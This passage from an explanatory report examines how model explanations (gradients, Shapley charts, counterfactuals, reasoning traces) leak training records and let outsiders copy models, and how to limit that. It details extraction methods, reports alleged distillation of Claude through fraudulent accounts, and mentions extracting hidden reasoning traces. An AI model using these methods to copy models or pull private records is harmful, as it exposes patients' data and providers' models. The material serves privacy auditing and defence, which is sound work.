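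As with membership inference, the company should look at the most confident guesses as well as the average, especially when a condition is rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 patients have a rare inherited disorder. Guessing "no" for everyone is 98% accurate. If the second guesser flags 15 people and is right about 12, accuracy rises only to 98.9%, but a flagged person has an 80% chance of having the disorder, compared with 2% for the patients overall.

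If the model is linear, the company can skip the statistics for the answers on the form and assume that an outsider can calculate those answers from the chart.

For a chatbot, the company can put invented personal details into test questions, then search the answers, traces and logs separately for those details. Searching for exact matches will miss some leaks, because models may translate a record or reveal a fact without quoting it. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, when asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who did not. The test should therefore also measure whether someone can guess the diagnosis from the refusals.

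## How explanations help to copy a model

An explanation can expose the model while revealing little about the visitor. Even if the software company keeps the model's weights on a server, a competitor may be able to calculate them from the server's answers if these include detailed explanations.

### One answer from a logistic regression

Suppose a logistic regression has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and an offset of 0.5. For the input (1, 1), it gives

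w·x + b = 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.818

The gradient is p(1 − p) times the weights, and p(1 − p) is 0.149, so

gradient = 0.149 × (2, −1) = (0.298, −0.149)

A competitor who sees the probability and the gradient can reverse these steps. Dividing the gradient by p(1 − p) gives the weights, (2, −1). The probability gives the weighted sum, because ln(0.818 ÷ 0.182) = 1.5. The weighted inputs contribute 1 of that, so the offset is 0.5. A single answer is therefore enough to recover the whole model, and rounding to three decimal places changes the recovered numbers by less than half a percent.

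*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula for a model whose inputs are the 784 pixels of a small picture. A competitor who saw only the model's probabilities would need 784 queries to copy it. The clinic's model has thirteen parameters, so the gradient saves a competitor only twelve visits to the page. The saving grows with the number of inputs.

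Hiding the probability helps only a little, because the gradient still shows that one weight is twice the size of the other and has the opposite sign. Shapley values also leak a linear model's weights. The Shapley charts for two invented patients who differ in all twelve answers are enough to reveal all twelve weights.

### Networks with a hidden layer

The gradient of a neural network changes from place to place, so one answer is not enough. Milli and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of h units:

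f(x) = w₁ × max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h × max(A_h·x, 0)

Each unit contributes nothing until its weighted input A·x becomes positive. Between the points where units switch on or off, the function is linear, so its gradient is constant. If the gradient changes from (3, 0) to (3, 2) when a unit switches on, the difference, (0, 2), comes from that unit.

An attacker can find the switching points by binary search. The attacker takes two inputs with different gradients, asks for the gradient halfway between them, and keeps a half in which the gradient changes. Repeating this along one long line of inputs gives the weights of every unit, except for their signs. The attacker can then work out the signs from the outputs at 2h more points.

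Milli and colleagues proved that this algorithm succeeds with high probability. For a network with h hidden units, it needs a number of queries proportional to h log h, however many inputs the network has. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. Each prediction gives one number, so an attacker who sees only predictions needs tens of thousands of them. Each gradient gives 784 numbers, so the minimum falls to about 100 queries. The theorem assumes exact gradients and linearly independent units, so it does not cover networks with more hidden units than inputs. It also does not cover deeper networks.

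For those, the team trained a copy to match both the target's predictions and its gradients. When the target was a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained only on predictions needed 1,000 queries. The attack also worked with random noise instead of pictures of digits: 10 gradient queries produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 prediction queries produced one with 71%.

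Larger networks were harder to copy. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image classifiers, gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the attacker tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

SmoothGrad helped the attacker about as much as plain gradients did. In the membership tests by Shokri and colleagues, however, attacks that used SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. A company could therefore choose an explanation method that passes a privacy audit and still makes its model easy to copy.

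### What the query budgets mean

An attacker who wants to copy a large network but has no suitable pictures can train a generator, another network that invents pictures on which the copy and the target disagree. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the target's output responds to each pixel. Without explanations, the attacker has to estimate this from many slightly altered queries, but a method called MEGEX reads it from gradient explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that MEGEX reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, after 2.5 million queries, while the method without explanations needed 20 million.

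The table converts these budgets into time, assuming one query a second.

| Target and result | With gradients | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 95% accuracy | 10 queries, 10 seconds | 1,000 queries, 17 minutes |
| Small CIFAR-10 network, copied by matching gradients | 100 queries, under 2 minutes | 10,000 queries, 2.8 hours |
| Larger CIFAR-10 network, copied by MEGEX to 81% accuracy | 2.5 million queries, 29 days | 20 million queries, 231 days |

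Ten queries look like ordinary use of a website. A company is much more likely to notice 2.5 million queries, but an attacker with many accounts could send that many within days.

Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on the alternatives. If each query cost a tenth of a cent, MEGEX would cost $2,500 and the method without explanations $20,000. Paying people five cents a picture to label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures would also cost $2,500. An attacker who only wants a classifier for such pictures might as well pay for the labels. Extraction makes more sense when the training data are private, as hospital records are, or when the attacker wants to study the original model's mistakes.

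Comparing budgets across studies is risky because the studies count different things. Oksuz and colleagues point out that one request for a SHAP or LIME chart can make the server run the model many times. A study that counts requests will therefore report a much smaller budget than one that counts runs, even if the attack is the same.

### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

A counterfactual contains fewer numbers than a set of gradients for every output, but it lies close to the decision boundary, where a copy is most likely to go wrong. For a linear model, one counterfactual may be enough to copy every decision. Suppose the two-input model above refers patients at a probability of 50%. The nearest counterfactual to (1, 1), measured in a straight line, is (0.4, 1.3). The change of (−0.6, 0.3) is −0.3 times the weights, because the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right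 angle. A competitor now knows a point on the boundary and the boundary's orientation, and can reproduce every referral decision. The competitor still can't determine the model's probabilities, because weights of (4, −2) and an offset of 1 would give the same boundary.

When distance is measured as Wachter and colleagues suggest, a counterfactual usually changes only one or two answers, so the change is no longer in the direction of the model's weights. The counterfactual still gives a point on the decision boundary, and twelve such points generally determine the boundary of a linear model with twelve inputs.

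An attacker can use counterfactuals as extra training data to copy a neural network. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied a network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each query returned a prediction and one counterfactual, which by definition has the opposite prediction. They trained the copy on both and measured how often its predictions matched the target's.

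| What the attacker knows about the population | Agreement after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Has real records from it | 94% to 95% |
| Knows how common each answer is, but not which answers go together | about 93% |
| Knows only the possible answers | 84% to 86% |

A conventional attack with 8,059 predictions from real records reached 81%. This suggests that counterfactuals help even an attacker who knows nothing about the population, but the evidence is weak because the conventional copy had probably learned to answer "low income" for almost everyone. It predicted people's actual incomes with 76% accuracy, and about 76% of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less. If the copy did learn this, an attacker could reach roughly 81% by always answering "low income", so 84% to 86% is a small improvement and 93% is a large one.

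Counterfactuals prevent this failure because they supply equal numbers of examples from both sides of the boundary. A conventional attacker could also choose balanced queries, which would have made a fairer comparison. Aïvodji and colleagues found that several varied counterfactuals per query produced better copies than one. Varied suggestions are also more useful to a patient, who may find it easier to stop smoking than to lower their cholesterol.

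### Exact copies of decision trees

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) showed in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* that an attacker can exactly copy decision trees, and forests made of many trees. Suppose a clinic uses a decision tree to refer anyone who has a systolic blood pressure above 150 or is over 70. The attacker starts with all possible patients aged 20 to 100 with pressures from 80 to 200, and measures distance as a share of each range.

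1. The attacker enters the middle patient, aged 60 with a pressure of 140. The model does not refer this patient, and the nearest counterfactual raises the pressure to just over 150. The attacker divides the patients at 150.
2. Among patients above 150, the attacker asks for a counterfactual to the middle patient and gets none. The model must refer all of them.
3. Among patients at or below 150, the middle patient is 60 with a pressure of 115. The nearest counterfactual raises the age to just over 70, so the attacker divides this group at 70.
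4. Neither of the two remaining groups contains a counterfactual, so the model gives everyone within each group the same decision.

After five requests for counterfactuals, the attacker has the complete model and can prove that nothing is missing. An attacker who trains a copy on examples cannot prove this, because the copy may agree with the target model on 99% of typical patients and still lack the branch for young women with very high blood pressure.

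In experiments on public datasets, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier exact attack that requires the service to reveal which leaf of the tree each input reaches. The attack can need far more queries in the worst case, where a tree divides the patients into a grid and each feature multiplies the number of regions. With five dividing points on each of twelve features, there could be 6¹², or about two billion, regions. The forests in the tests were far from this extreme, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forests.

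The guarantee also requires the service to return the nearest possible counterfactual within a region that the caller chooses. Most patients would never need that much control, but a page that lets visitors mark their age as unchangeable gives them some of it. If the service returned approximate counterfactuals, the proof would no longer hold, but the model might not be any safer. When Khouna and colleagues tested the older attacks that train a copy, approximate counterfactuals produced better copies than exact ones, probably because they were more varied.

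### Attributions as a guide

LIME and SHAP usually give an attacker less direct help. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) uses them to decide which query to send next. The attacker starts with a few realistic records and requests an explanation for each. If LIME shows that a prediction depends on blood pressure being above 140, the attacker resubmits the patient's record with a value just below 140. SHAP ranks features by importance but gives no thresholds, so the attacker has to guess how far to change the top ones. The attacker repeats this process with the new records, then trains a copy of the model on all of them.

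A copy of a decision tree for the census data, made with 1,000 queries and SHAP, agreed with the target 93.7% of the time. PathFinding needed 18,323 queries to make an exact copy. For a logistic regression that classifies breast tumours, a copy made with 100 queries agreed with the target 99.2% of the time.

These results give little evidence of how much the explanations contributed. In the SHAP tests, the attacker began with five real records per class, and for the tumour data, a copy trained on such records alone could already do well. The other comparisons were with published attacks that aim for exact copies or search differently. On a mushroom dataset, extra queries guided by SHAP hardly improved most copies. Running the same search with randomly chosen features would have measured the benefit of the explanations more directly.

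AUTOLYCUS fails on images when it treats each pixel as a separate feature. A single pixel has almost no effect on a classifier, so the scores all look alike and don't help the attacker choose a useful query. The clinic's twelve answers are much better suited to the attack because each one is meaningful on its own.

Attributions can still help an attacker copy an image model if the attacker trains the copy to reproduce the target's whole attribution maps as well as its predictions. Oksuz and colleagues consider a study by Yan and colleagues a cleaner comparison than most because it used one design with and without the maps. The maps raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10. In a related study, attackers who produced their own maps from the target's predictions kept part of the advantage, so a company cannot eliminate it by withholding the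 maps.

### Reasoning traces and distillation

A competitor can train its own model on the reasoning traces that a language model shows to users. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. If a question has a one-word answer, a copy trained only on the answer learns from one or two tokens, while a copy trained on a 2,000-token trace learns from all 2,000, including the intermediate steps.

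DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed the value of such data when it released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, most of them with reasoning, and trained smaller open models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead, without R1's examples. The comparison does not separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answers, because the examples contained both.

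In September 2024, OpenAI hid the raw traces of its first reasoning model, o1, and showed users a summary instead. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the traces. The monitoring argument is that a company can learn more from traces if it hasn't trained the model to make them presentable, but it may not want customers to read such traces. This argument would apply even if nobody tried to copy the model.

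Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its Claude models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs.

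These are accusations from competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's as allegations. Anthropic also used its accusations to argue for export controls on chips. It said it traced the accounts through payment methods and technical data about the requests, but gave no measurement of how much the exchanges improved the rivals' models.

If Anthropic's figures are right, hiding traces addresses only part of the problem. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic says it targeted coding and the use of software tools, which a rival can learn from finished work. Even when traces are hidden, a rival can ask the model for a new explanation, as DeepSeek allegedly did. That explanation may differ from the original reasoning, but it can still be useful training data if it leads to the right answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) investigates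 whether showing only final answers or short summaries protects a model's reasoning ability from being copied.

Users lose a way to check the model's work when they can't see its full trace. Suppose the clinic's chatbot tells the visitor with the painful left arm to mention the 25% risk at the next routine appointment. A full trace might show that the model never considered the arm. A summary could leave out that gap, and the answer alone would not show whether the model had considered the symptom or overlooked it. A trace is not a reliable record of everything that influenced the answer, so reading it would catch only some of these mistakes.

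Auditors also lose evidence, such as the leaks that Otroshi Shahreza found in traces but not in answers. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), a study of how to extract hidden traces, used only open-weight models because major providers' terms of service restrict reverse engineering and the training of competing models on their outputs. Researchers who follow those terms have to do most of their work on hidden reasoning with models whose traces are visible.

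## Choosing what an explanation may disclose

A company that hides its explanations takes away a check on the model, while one that publishes them in full detail may expose people's records or the model itself. Most companies need something in between, and the right choice depends on how an outsider could obtain an explanation. Oksuz and colleagues identify five routes in the 25 attack studies they compare:

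- The service returns it. An attacker fills in the clinic's form and reads the chart.
- The attacker derives it. The attacker collects risk scores, trains a surrogate model on them, and computes charts from the surrogate.
- Someone else's report leaks. A thief copies a visitor's chart from the clinic's files, or the visitor posts it online.
- An insider has privileged access. A developer's debugging tools show how strongly each training record influenced a result.
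- The company releases a global model, such as a decision tree that imitates the whole risk model.

No single control covers all five routes. For example, removing the chart from the page stops attackers from requesting it, but they can still derive one from the scores.

| Control | Routes it restricts | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | All five, if the explanation does not use the training data again | Training records | The explained record and the model |
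| Private explanation algorithm | Returned by the service | The records used to compute the explanation | The explained record and the model |
| Clipping, masking and noise | Returned by the service | Training records, in tests so far | Anything the attacker derives from scores |
| Query limits | Returned by the service, derived by the attacker | Mainly the model | Leaked reports, and attackers with many accounts |
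| Access control and deletion | Leaked reports, privileged access | The explained record, and training records seen by insiders | Copies that the visitor shares |
| Testing before release | Global model | Training records and the model | Whatever the tests miss, permanently |

Controls that alter the chart work only while the model stays on a server, since anyone with the weights can compute an exact one.

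### What private training covers

The guarantee of differentially private training extends to any explanation that the company computes without going back to the data. The proof is short. Let T be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one patient. Take any set S of possible charts for a given visitor, and let M be the set of models that would produce a chart in S. Then

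Pr[chart from D ∈ S] = Pr[T(D) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) ∈ M] = e^ε × Pr[chart from D′ ∈ S]

This is the post-processing argument. It applies to any chart, however detailed.

The inequality compares two groups of patients but keeps the visitor the same, so it doesn't limit what the chart reveals about the visitor. In the earlier example, an outsider worked out from one bar that a visitor was 65. Suppose private training changes the weight for age from 0.03 to 0.027, which shrinks the visitor's bar from 0.45 to 0.405. The outsider can measure the new weight as before and, using the mean age of 50, still calculate the visitor's age as 50 + 0.405 ÷ 0.027 = 65.

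Private training does not prevent copying. The noise added during training becomes part of the weights, so a competitor who recovers the weights gets the same model the company uses.

It can also make explanations less useful. Oksuz and colleagues report that practical settings reduced membership inference in Liu and colleagues' tests but could substantially damage both predictions and explanations. Noise may also shift the decision boundary, so that the change recommended to a patient in a counterfactual is larger than necessary or hard to achieve.

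### Private explanation algorithms

Records that an explanation reuses, such as those behind some SHAP charts, need separate protection. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, designed algorithms to protect such records. Like LIME, these algorithms fit a simple linear model near one input, but they use the original model's outputs on real records. They fit the model in many small steps and add random noise to each one. A single record has less influence on each step as the dataset grows, so larger datasets need less noise.

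Each new chart uses up some of the privacy budget. If every chart has ε = 0.1, then 100 charts have a combined ε of 10. A tighter calculation, which allows a small chance of failure, gives about 5.9. Even at that value, one patient's record could make some outcomes more than 300 times as likely.

Patel and colleagues save budget by reusing earlier explanations:

1. If a new visitor's answers are very close to those of an earlier visitor, the service returns the earlier explanation at no cost.
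2. Otherwise, the fitting starts from an earlier explanation that already works fairly well, so it needs fewer steps.
3. Once the budget has run out, the service fits new explanations to the published ones and never uses the private records again.

Stopping after 1,000 steps instead of 10,000 also saves about two thirds of the privacy budget. For a dataset of 100 million records, Patel and colleagues calculate that this raises the bound on the error only from 0.19 to 0.22.

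The clinic's supplier has only 1,000 records. With twelve answers and δ = 0.00001, the paper's accuracy guarantee allows about 20 steps per chart at ε = 1 and less than one at ε = 0.1. The supplier would do better to compute its charts from invented reference patients based on published health statistics, because the charts would then use no private records. If the invented patients don't resemble the real ones, however, the charts may misrepresent how the model behaves.

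### Private tree ensembles

In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) measured how private training changes explanations. They trained forests of 10, 100 or 1,000 decision trees on census, credit-card, criminal-justice and student records, with ε from 0.001 to 1. The training algorithm chooses each tree's questions at random and uses the private records only to set the prediction at the end of each branch. To explain a prediction, the method selects the best trees that agree with the forest's prediction and merges their conditions into a list, with entries such as "paid on time in each of the last three months".

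The lists were less precise at ε = 0.001 and 0.01: their conditions matched the stated prediction less often. At 0.1 and 1, precision moved back towards the 66% to 82% range of the non-private forests with ten trees. Model accuracy also fell most at the smallest values of ε.

The features in the private and non-private lists overlapped by 39% to 87% with ten trees. With 1,000 trees, the overlap was 88% to 100%, largely because the lists were long enough to include most of the features. The thresholds in the shared conditions also shifted, but the size of the shift did not depend on ε, so the random choice of questions may have caused it. Comparing two non-private forests would help to settle this.

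Membership inference did no better than chance against the private forests, but this is limited evidence that the privacy protection worked, because three of the four non-private forests also resisted the attack. The non-private forests had little to leak because they had learned little. They were about 76% accurate on the census records and 78% on the credit-card records, roughly what someone would score by always giving the more common answer.

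The privacy argument also has a gap. Allana and colleagues apply post-processing to their explanations, but the method uses the training records again to measure the trees' accuracy, which partly determines their ranking. As described, the forest's ε does not cover the explanations, and the attacks targeted only the models. Ranking the trees on public or invented records instead would close the gap.

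### Clipping, masking and noise

Altering an explanation just before releasing it takes less computation than retraining the model. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 15 explanation methods and three sets of images.

Ben Hmida and colleagues began with a new membership attack that uses only the explanation, without the model's score or label. The attacker trains a shadow model, computes explanations for pictures inside and outside its training data, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They report that explanation methods with default settings leaked up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier tests had found.

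For methods with adjustable settings, such as SHAP and LIME, they searched for settings that leaked less, for example by dividing the picture into fewer, larger regions. For the other methods, they reduced the leak by making three changes in sequence. Suppose the clinic's chart shows 12 points for smoking, 7 for blood pressure and 0.4 for age.

1. Clipping limits extreme scores. With a maximum of 8, smoking falls to 8.
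2. Masking removes weak scores. With a minimum of 1, age falls to 0.
3. Noise shifts each score at random. Smoking might become 7.4 and blood pressure 7.9.

In this example, the altered chart puts blood pressure above smoking, although smoking originally mattered far more.

The table shows the share of training-set members that the attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, before and after these measures. The Anchors method lists conditions sufficient to keep the prediction the same.

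| Explanation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.04% → 0% | 11.80% → 0.06% | 28.83% → 0.29% |
| LIME | 10.26% → 0.12% | 10.26% → 1.07% | 21.52% → 0.13% |
| Input gradient | 5.24% → 0.06% | 18.84% → 0% | 5.84% → 0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.88% → 0.34% | 16.42% → 4.02% | 43.52% → 15.88% |
| Anchors | 45.44% → 14.16% | 43.32% → 20.02% | 80.80% → 0% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that the changes reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. A large reduction can still leave a serious leak. Integrated Gradients on road signs leaked 64% less after the changes, but the attack still found almost one member in six.

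The 3.3% utility figure is weak evidence that a patient would still learn the right reasons, because it measures stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A chart that showed everyone the same bars would be perfectly stable but useless. On road signs, noise alone removed nearly all of the leak from two gradient methods and improved their stability scores by at least 84%. The team also tried a measure of how faithfully explanations reflect the model, but dropped it because its values varied too much between methods.

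The leakage figures before the changes may be too high. When the shadow model's members and non-members came from the same population, the attack found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10. The attack improved after the team drew the non-members from a different population, so it may partly detect unfamiliar pictures instead of membership. The team also reported the best of 20 random seeds and let the attacker's shadow model train on some of the target model's training pictures. When the shadow model trained on separate pictures, the result for LIME on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.26% to 4.6%, although a few other methods leaked slightly more.

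Private training gave similar protection for many of the methods but made the models 2.5% to 10% less useful. It did little for ProtoDash, which explains a prediction by showing representative examples. On CIFAR-10, private training reduced the attack's success against ProtoDash only from 14.9% to 13.84%, while adjusting the method's settings reduced it to zero. The post-processing argument does not cover explanations that select examples from the data.

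Clipping, masking and noise come with no formal guarantee, so a company should retrain the attack on the altered charts before relying on these defences. The server should also return the same noisy chart whenever it receives the same answers. If it added fresh noise each time, an attacker could request the same chart 100 times, average the results and reduce the noise to a tenth.

### Counterfactuals after private training

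*Explanations Leak*, the February 2026 study of brain recordings, also repeated its membership attack after private training.

| Training | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| ε = 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| ε = 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| ε = 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| ε = 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

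With counterfactuals, the attack was slightly more accurate at ε = 3 than with no privacy protection. This may be because the program that generated the counterfactuals used the training data, so the model's ε does not cover its output.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. In an evenly split test, an attacker who was right 26% of the time could reverse every guess and be right 74% of the time. The test was probably uneven. The study used 45% of its data to train the model and 10% for validation. If the attack test drew on those two groups in the same proportions, 82% of its records were members, and an attacker who labelled every record a member would have been more accurate than every result in the table. The counterfactuals may only have made the attack label more records as members, which is consistent with its precision staying between 67% and 71%.

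### Protecting only one output

A defence can protect one output and leave another exposed. MemGuard adds carefully chosen noise to a model's confidence scores to mislead membership attacks, but it does not change the feature attributions. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues tested their own explanation-based attack against MemGuard and still obtained an area under the ROC curve of 0.872 to 0.885. The clinic's page would have the same problem if it rounded the risk to the nearest 5% but printed exact bars that add up to the unrounded figure.

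Slightly perturbing the explanations also does little to prevent copying. In a study by Yan and colleagues that Oksuz and colleagues review, it changed the copied model's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on pictures of house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. A copy learns from many explanations, so it can pick up the overall pattern even if each one is slightly wrong.

### Query limits and stored reports

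Query limits work best against attacks that need many requests. If a service allows each account five charts a day, an attack that needs 2.5 million gradients, as MEGEX did, would take one account more than 1,300 years. It would take three weeks with the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in its distillation case. The same limit does not protect the clinic's model if that model is linear, because the charts for two invented patients reveal all twelve weights. Aïvodji and colleagues warned that an attack using few counterfactual queries can look like normal use.

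Limits on scores can slow attackers who derive their own explanations. These limits do not help when a report about another person leaks, because an attacker can practise on invented patients within the limit and then apply the method to the leaked report.

The clinic should therefore protect a stored chart as carefully as the answers behind it. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encryption, access only for staff who need it, audit logs and limits on how long the clinic keeps reports. These are standard measures, but researchers have proposed them for explanations without measuring how much they help. A clinic that produces 50 reports a day would have 18,250 for a thief to copy if it kept them for a year, compared with 1,500 if it deleted them after 30 days. The clinic must also delete the backups, and it cannot delete copies that visitors have already forwarded.

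### The legal minimum in the EU

European law limits how much a company can withhold. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor.

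The judges ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. The judges suggested that telling a person how much different data would have changed the result might be enough.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold further information. Under the ruling, a company that says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would expose a trade secret.

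The ruling leaves room for explanations that protect privacy, because a person can understand the reasons for a decision without seeing exact scores. But the form of explanation the judges suggested is close to a counterfactual, which can help a competitor locate the decision boundary. A company can reduce this risk by rounding the change given in the explanation, as long as the advice remains accurate.

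This right probably does not apply to the clinic's page if it only informs visitors and a doctor makes every decision. It could apply if the page automatically refused referrals. Under the GDPR, fully automated decisions based on health data also generally require the person's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. The right can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

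It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). But amendments in July postponed the obligations for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it already applies. However, the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, and a company could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply. A company that makes such decisions would be safer to prepare explanations now.

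The clinic's risk model is more likely to count as a medical device. The Act treats medical devices separately, and Article 86 does not cover them. Article 86 could cover the model if a public authority used it to decide who is eligible for care.

### A procedure for choosing an explanation

The aim is to find the least revealing explanation that each recipient can use.

1. Name the recipients and what each needs to do. The visitor has to decide whether to see a doctor, the doctor has to check that the result makes sense, and an auditor may need exact scores for many invented patients.

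2. List the possible explanations. For the clinic, they might be:

| Explanation | What it helps someone do | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the answers the model uses | Understand what the model considers | Very little |
| The three answers that raised the risk most | Decide what to discuss with a doctor | Likely habits and conditions |
| A label for each answer: small, moderate or large | Compare the causes | Approximate answers |
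| Exact bars | Check the result in detail | Exact answers and the model's weights |
| A counterfactual | See what would change the decision | Some answers and the decision boundary |
| Similar real patients | Compare cases | Training records |

3. Remove the explanations that do not work. Show each one to people like the intended recipients and check whether they draw the right conclusion, since people may like a chart that they misunderstand. Also remove any that fall below the legal minimum.

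4. Attack the ones that remain. Test what they reveal about training records, the explained record and the model, using the same rounding and additional outputs that the recipient will see. Less detail may protect one of these and not another. If "moderate" means a bar from 0.3 to 0.6, the label places the visitor in the earlier example between 60 and 70 instead of at exactly 65. But a competitor could find where the labels change for all twelve answers with about 14 requests, because each request tests all of them at once. The risk score alone would reveal a linear model after 13 requests, so the company should choose the clinic's chart to protect people and not to keep the model secret.

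5. Choose separately for the screen and for copies. The visitor already knows the answers, so the page can show them exact bars if the model has passed its membership audit. The version that the clinic emails or stores could name only the three main answers, or leave out the reasons altogether if nobody needs them later.

6. Restrict the remaining routes. Set query limits, decide who can open stored reports and when the clinic deletes them, and keep debugging tools away from staff who do not need them. Do not release a global surrogate until it has passed the same tests as the model.

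7. If every useful explanation reveals too much, change how the recipient gets it. A doctor could discuss the detailed chart with the patient in person, or an auditor could examine exact scores on the company's premises.

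## Deciding where to compute the explanation

The clinic could keep charts private by computing them on visitors' own devices. The company would then not receive the records being explained, but it would have to give every visitor the model or a surrogate, because the software has to run one of them to compute a chart.

### The controls that stop working

Suppose the company allows each visitor five charts a day, rounds the bars and adds noise to them. A server can enforce these rules because it produces every chart. If the model runs in the browser, a visitor can bypass them by opening the developer tools, running the model on a thousand invented patients, and calculating exact bars, gradients or counterfactuals. Removing the chart from the page does not prevent this, because the visitor can use other explanation software. The company also no longer sees the requests, so it cannot notice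 an attack.

Private training still works, because its guarantee covers any number of charts computed from the weights alone.

Rounding also keeps some of its value when a visitor shares a chart. Someone with the weights can compute an exact chart for any record they have, but an employer with a rounded printout does not have the visitor's record. The employer can use the weights to test any number of possible answers against the printed bars. Many sets of answers fit the same rounded chart, though, so a page that runs entirely on the device should still round the charts it emails.

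### How many times an explanation runs the model

The software may run the model thousands of times to produce the one chart the visitor sees. The table assumes the default settings of common libraries, twelve answers, and one reference patient whose answers replace those treated as unknown. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for many sets of known answers. The permutation method adds the answers one at a time in a random order, then repeats this in reverse.

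| Method | Model runs | At 70 ms per server call | At 2 ms per local run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 50 | 3.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Permutation SHAP | 260 | 18 s | 0.5 s |
| KernelSHAP | 2,072 | 145 s | 4 s |
| Exact Shapley values | 4,096 | 287 s | 8 s |
| LIME | 5,000 | 350 s | 10 s |

The SHAP documentation gives KernelSHAP's default number of model runs as twice the number of features plus 2,048. By default, LIME creates 5,000 altered copies of the input, and Captum's *Integrated Gradients* takes 50 steps from the baseline to the input. Each step also calculates a gradient, so it takes longer than an ordinary model run.

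These defaults suit general use but are often wasteful for a small model. With twelve answers, exact Shapley values take only about twice as many runs as KernelSHAP's estimate. The permutation method uses ten cycles of 26 runs each by default, but according to the SHAP documentation, one cycle gives exact values if features interact at most in pairs. According to SHAP's *Permutation explainer*, this method is now the library's default for tabular models with too many features for the exact calculation.

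If the clinic's model is a simple weighted score, the page doesn't need to run the model repeatedly, because each bar is the weight times the difference between the answer and the average. ModelOriented, which publishes an R package for SHAP values, recommends a direct method like this for additive models and calls it exponentially faster than the general methods.

By default, KernelSHAP (since version 0.47) and LIME keep only the ten most important features. A chart of the clinic's twelve answers could therefore show no effect for two answers that did affect the score.

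### Why batching matters more than location

The 145 seconds in the table is the total for 2,072 requests sent one after another. Developers don't need to send them this way, because SHAP and LIME are both designed for models that accept many rows at once. All 2,072 rows, with twelve four-byte numbers in each, fit into one upload of about 100 KB, which takes 80 ms at 10 Mbit/s. If the round trip takes 50 ms and the server processes the batch in 20 ms, the total is 150 ms.

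Running the explanation software on the server is faster still. The device sends only the twelve original answers, and the server creates the altered copies. If the batch again takes 20 ms, the visitor waits about 70 ms.

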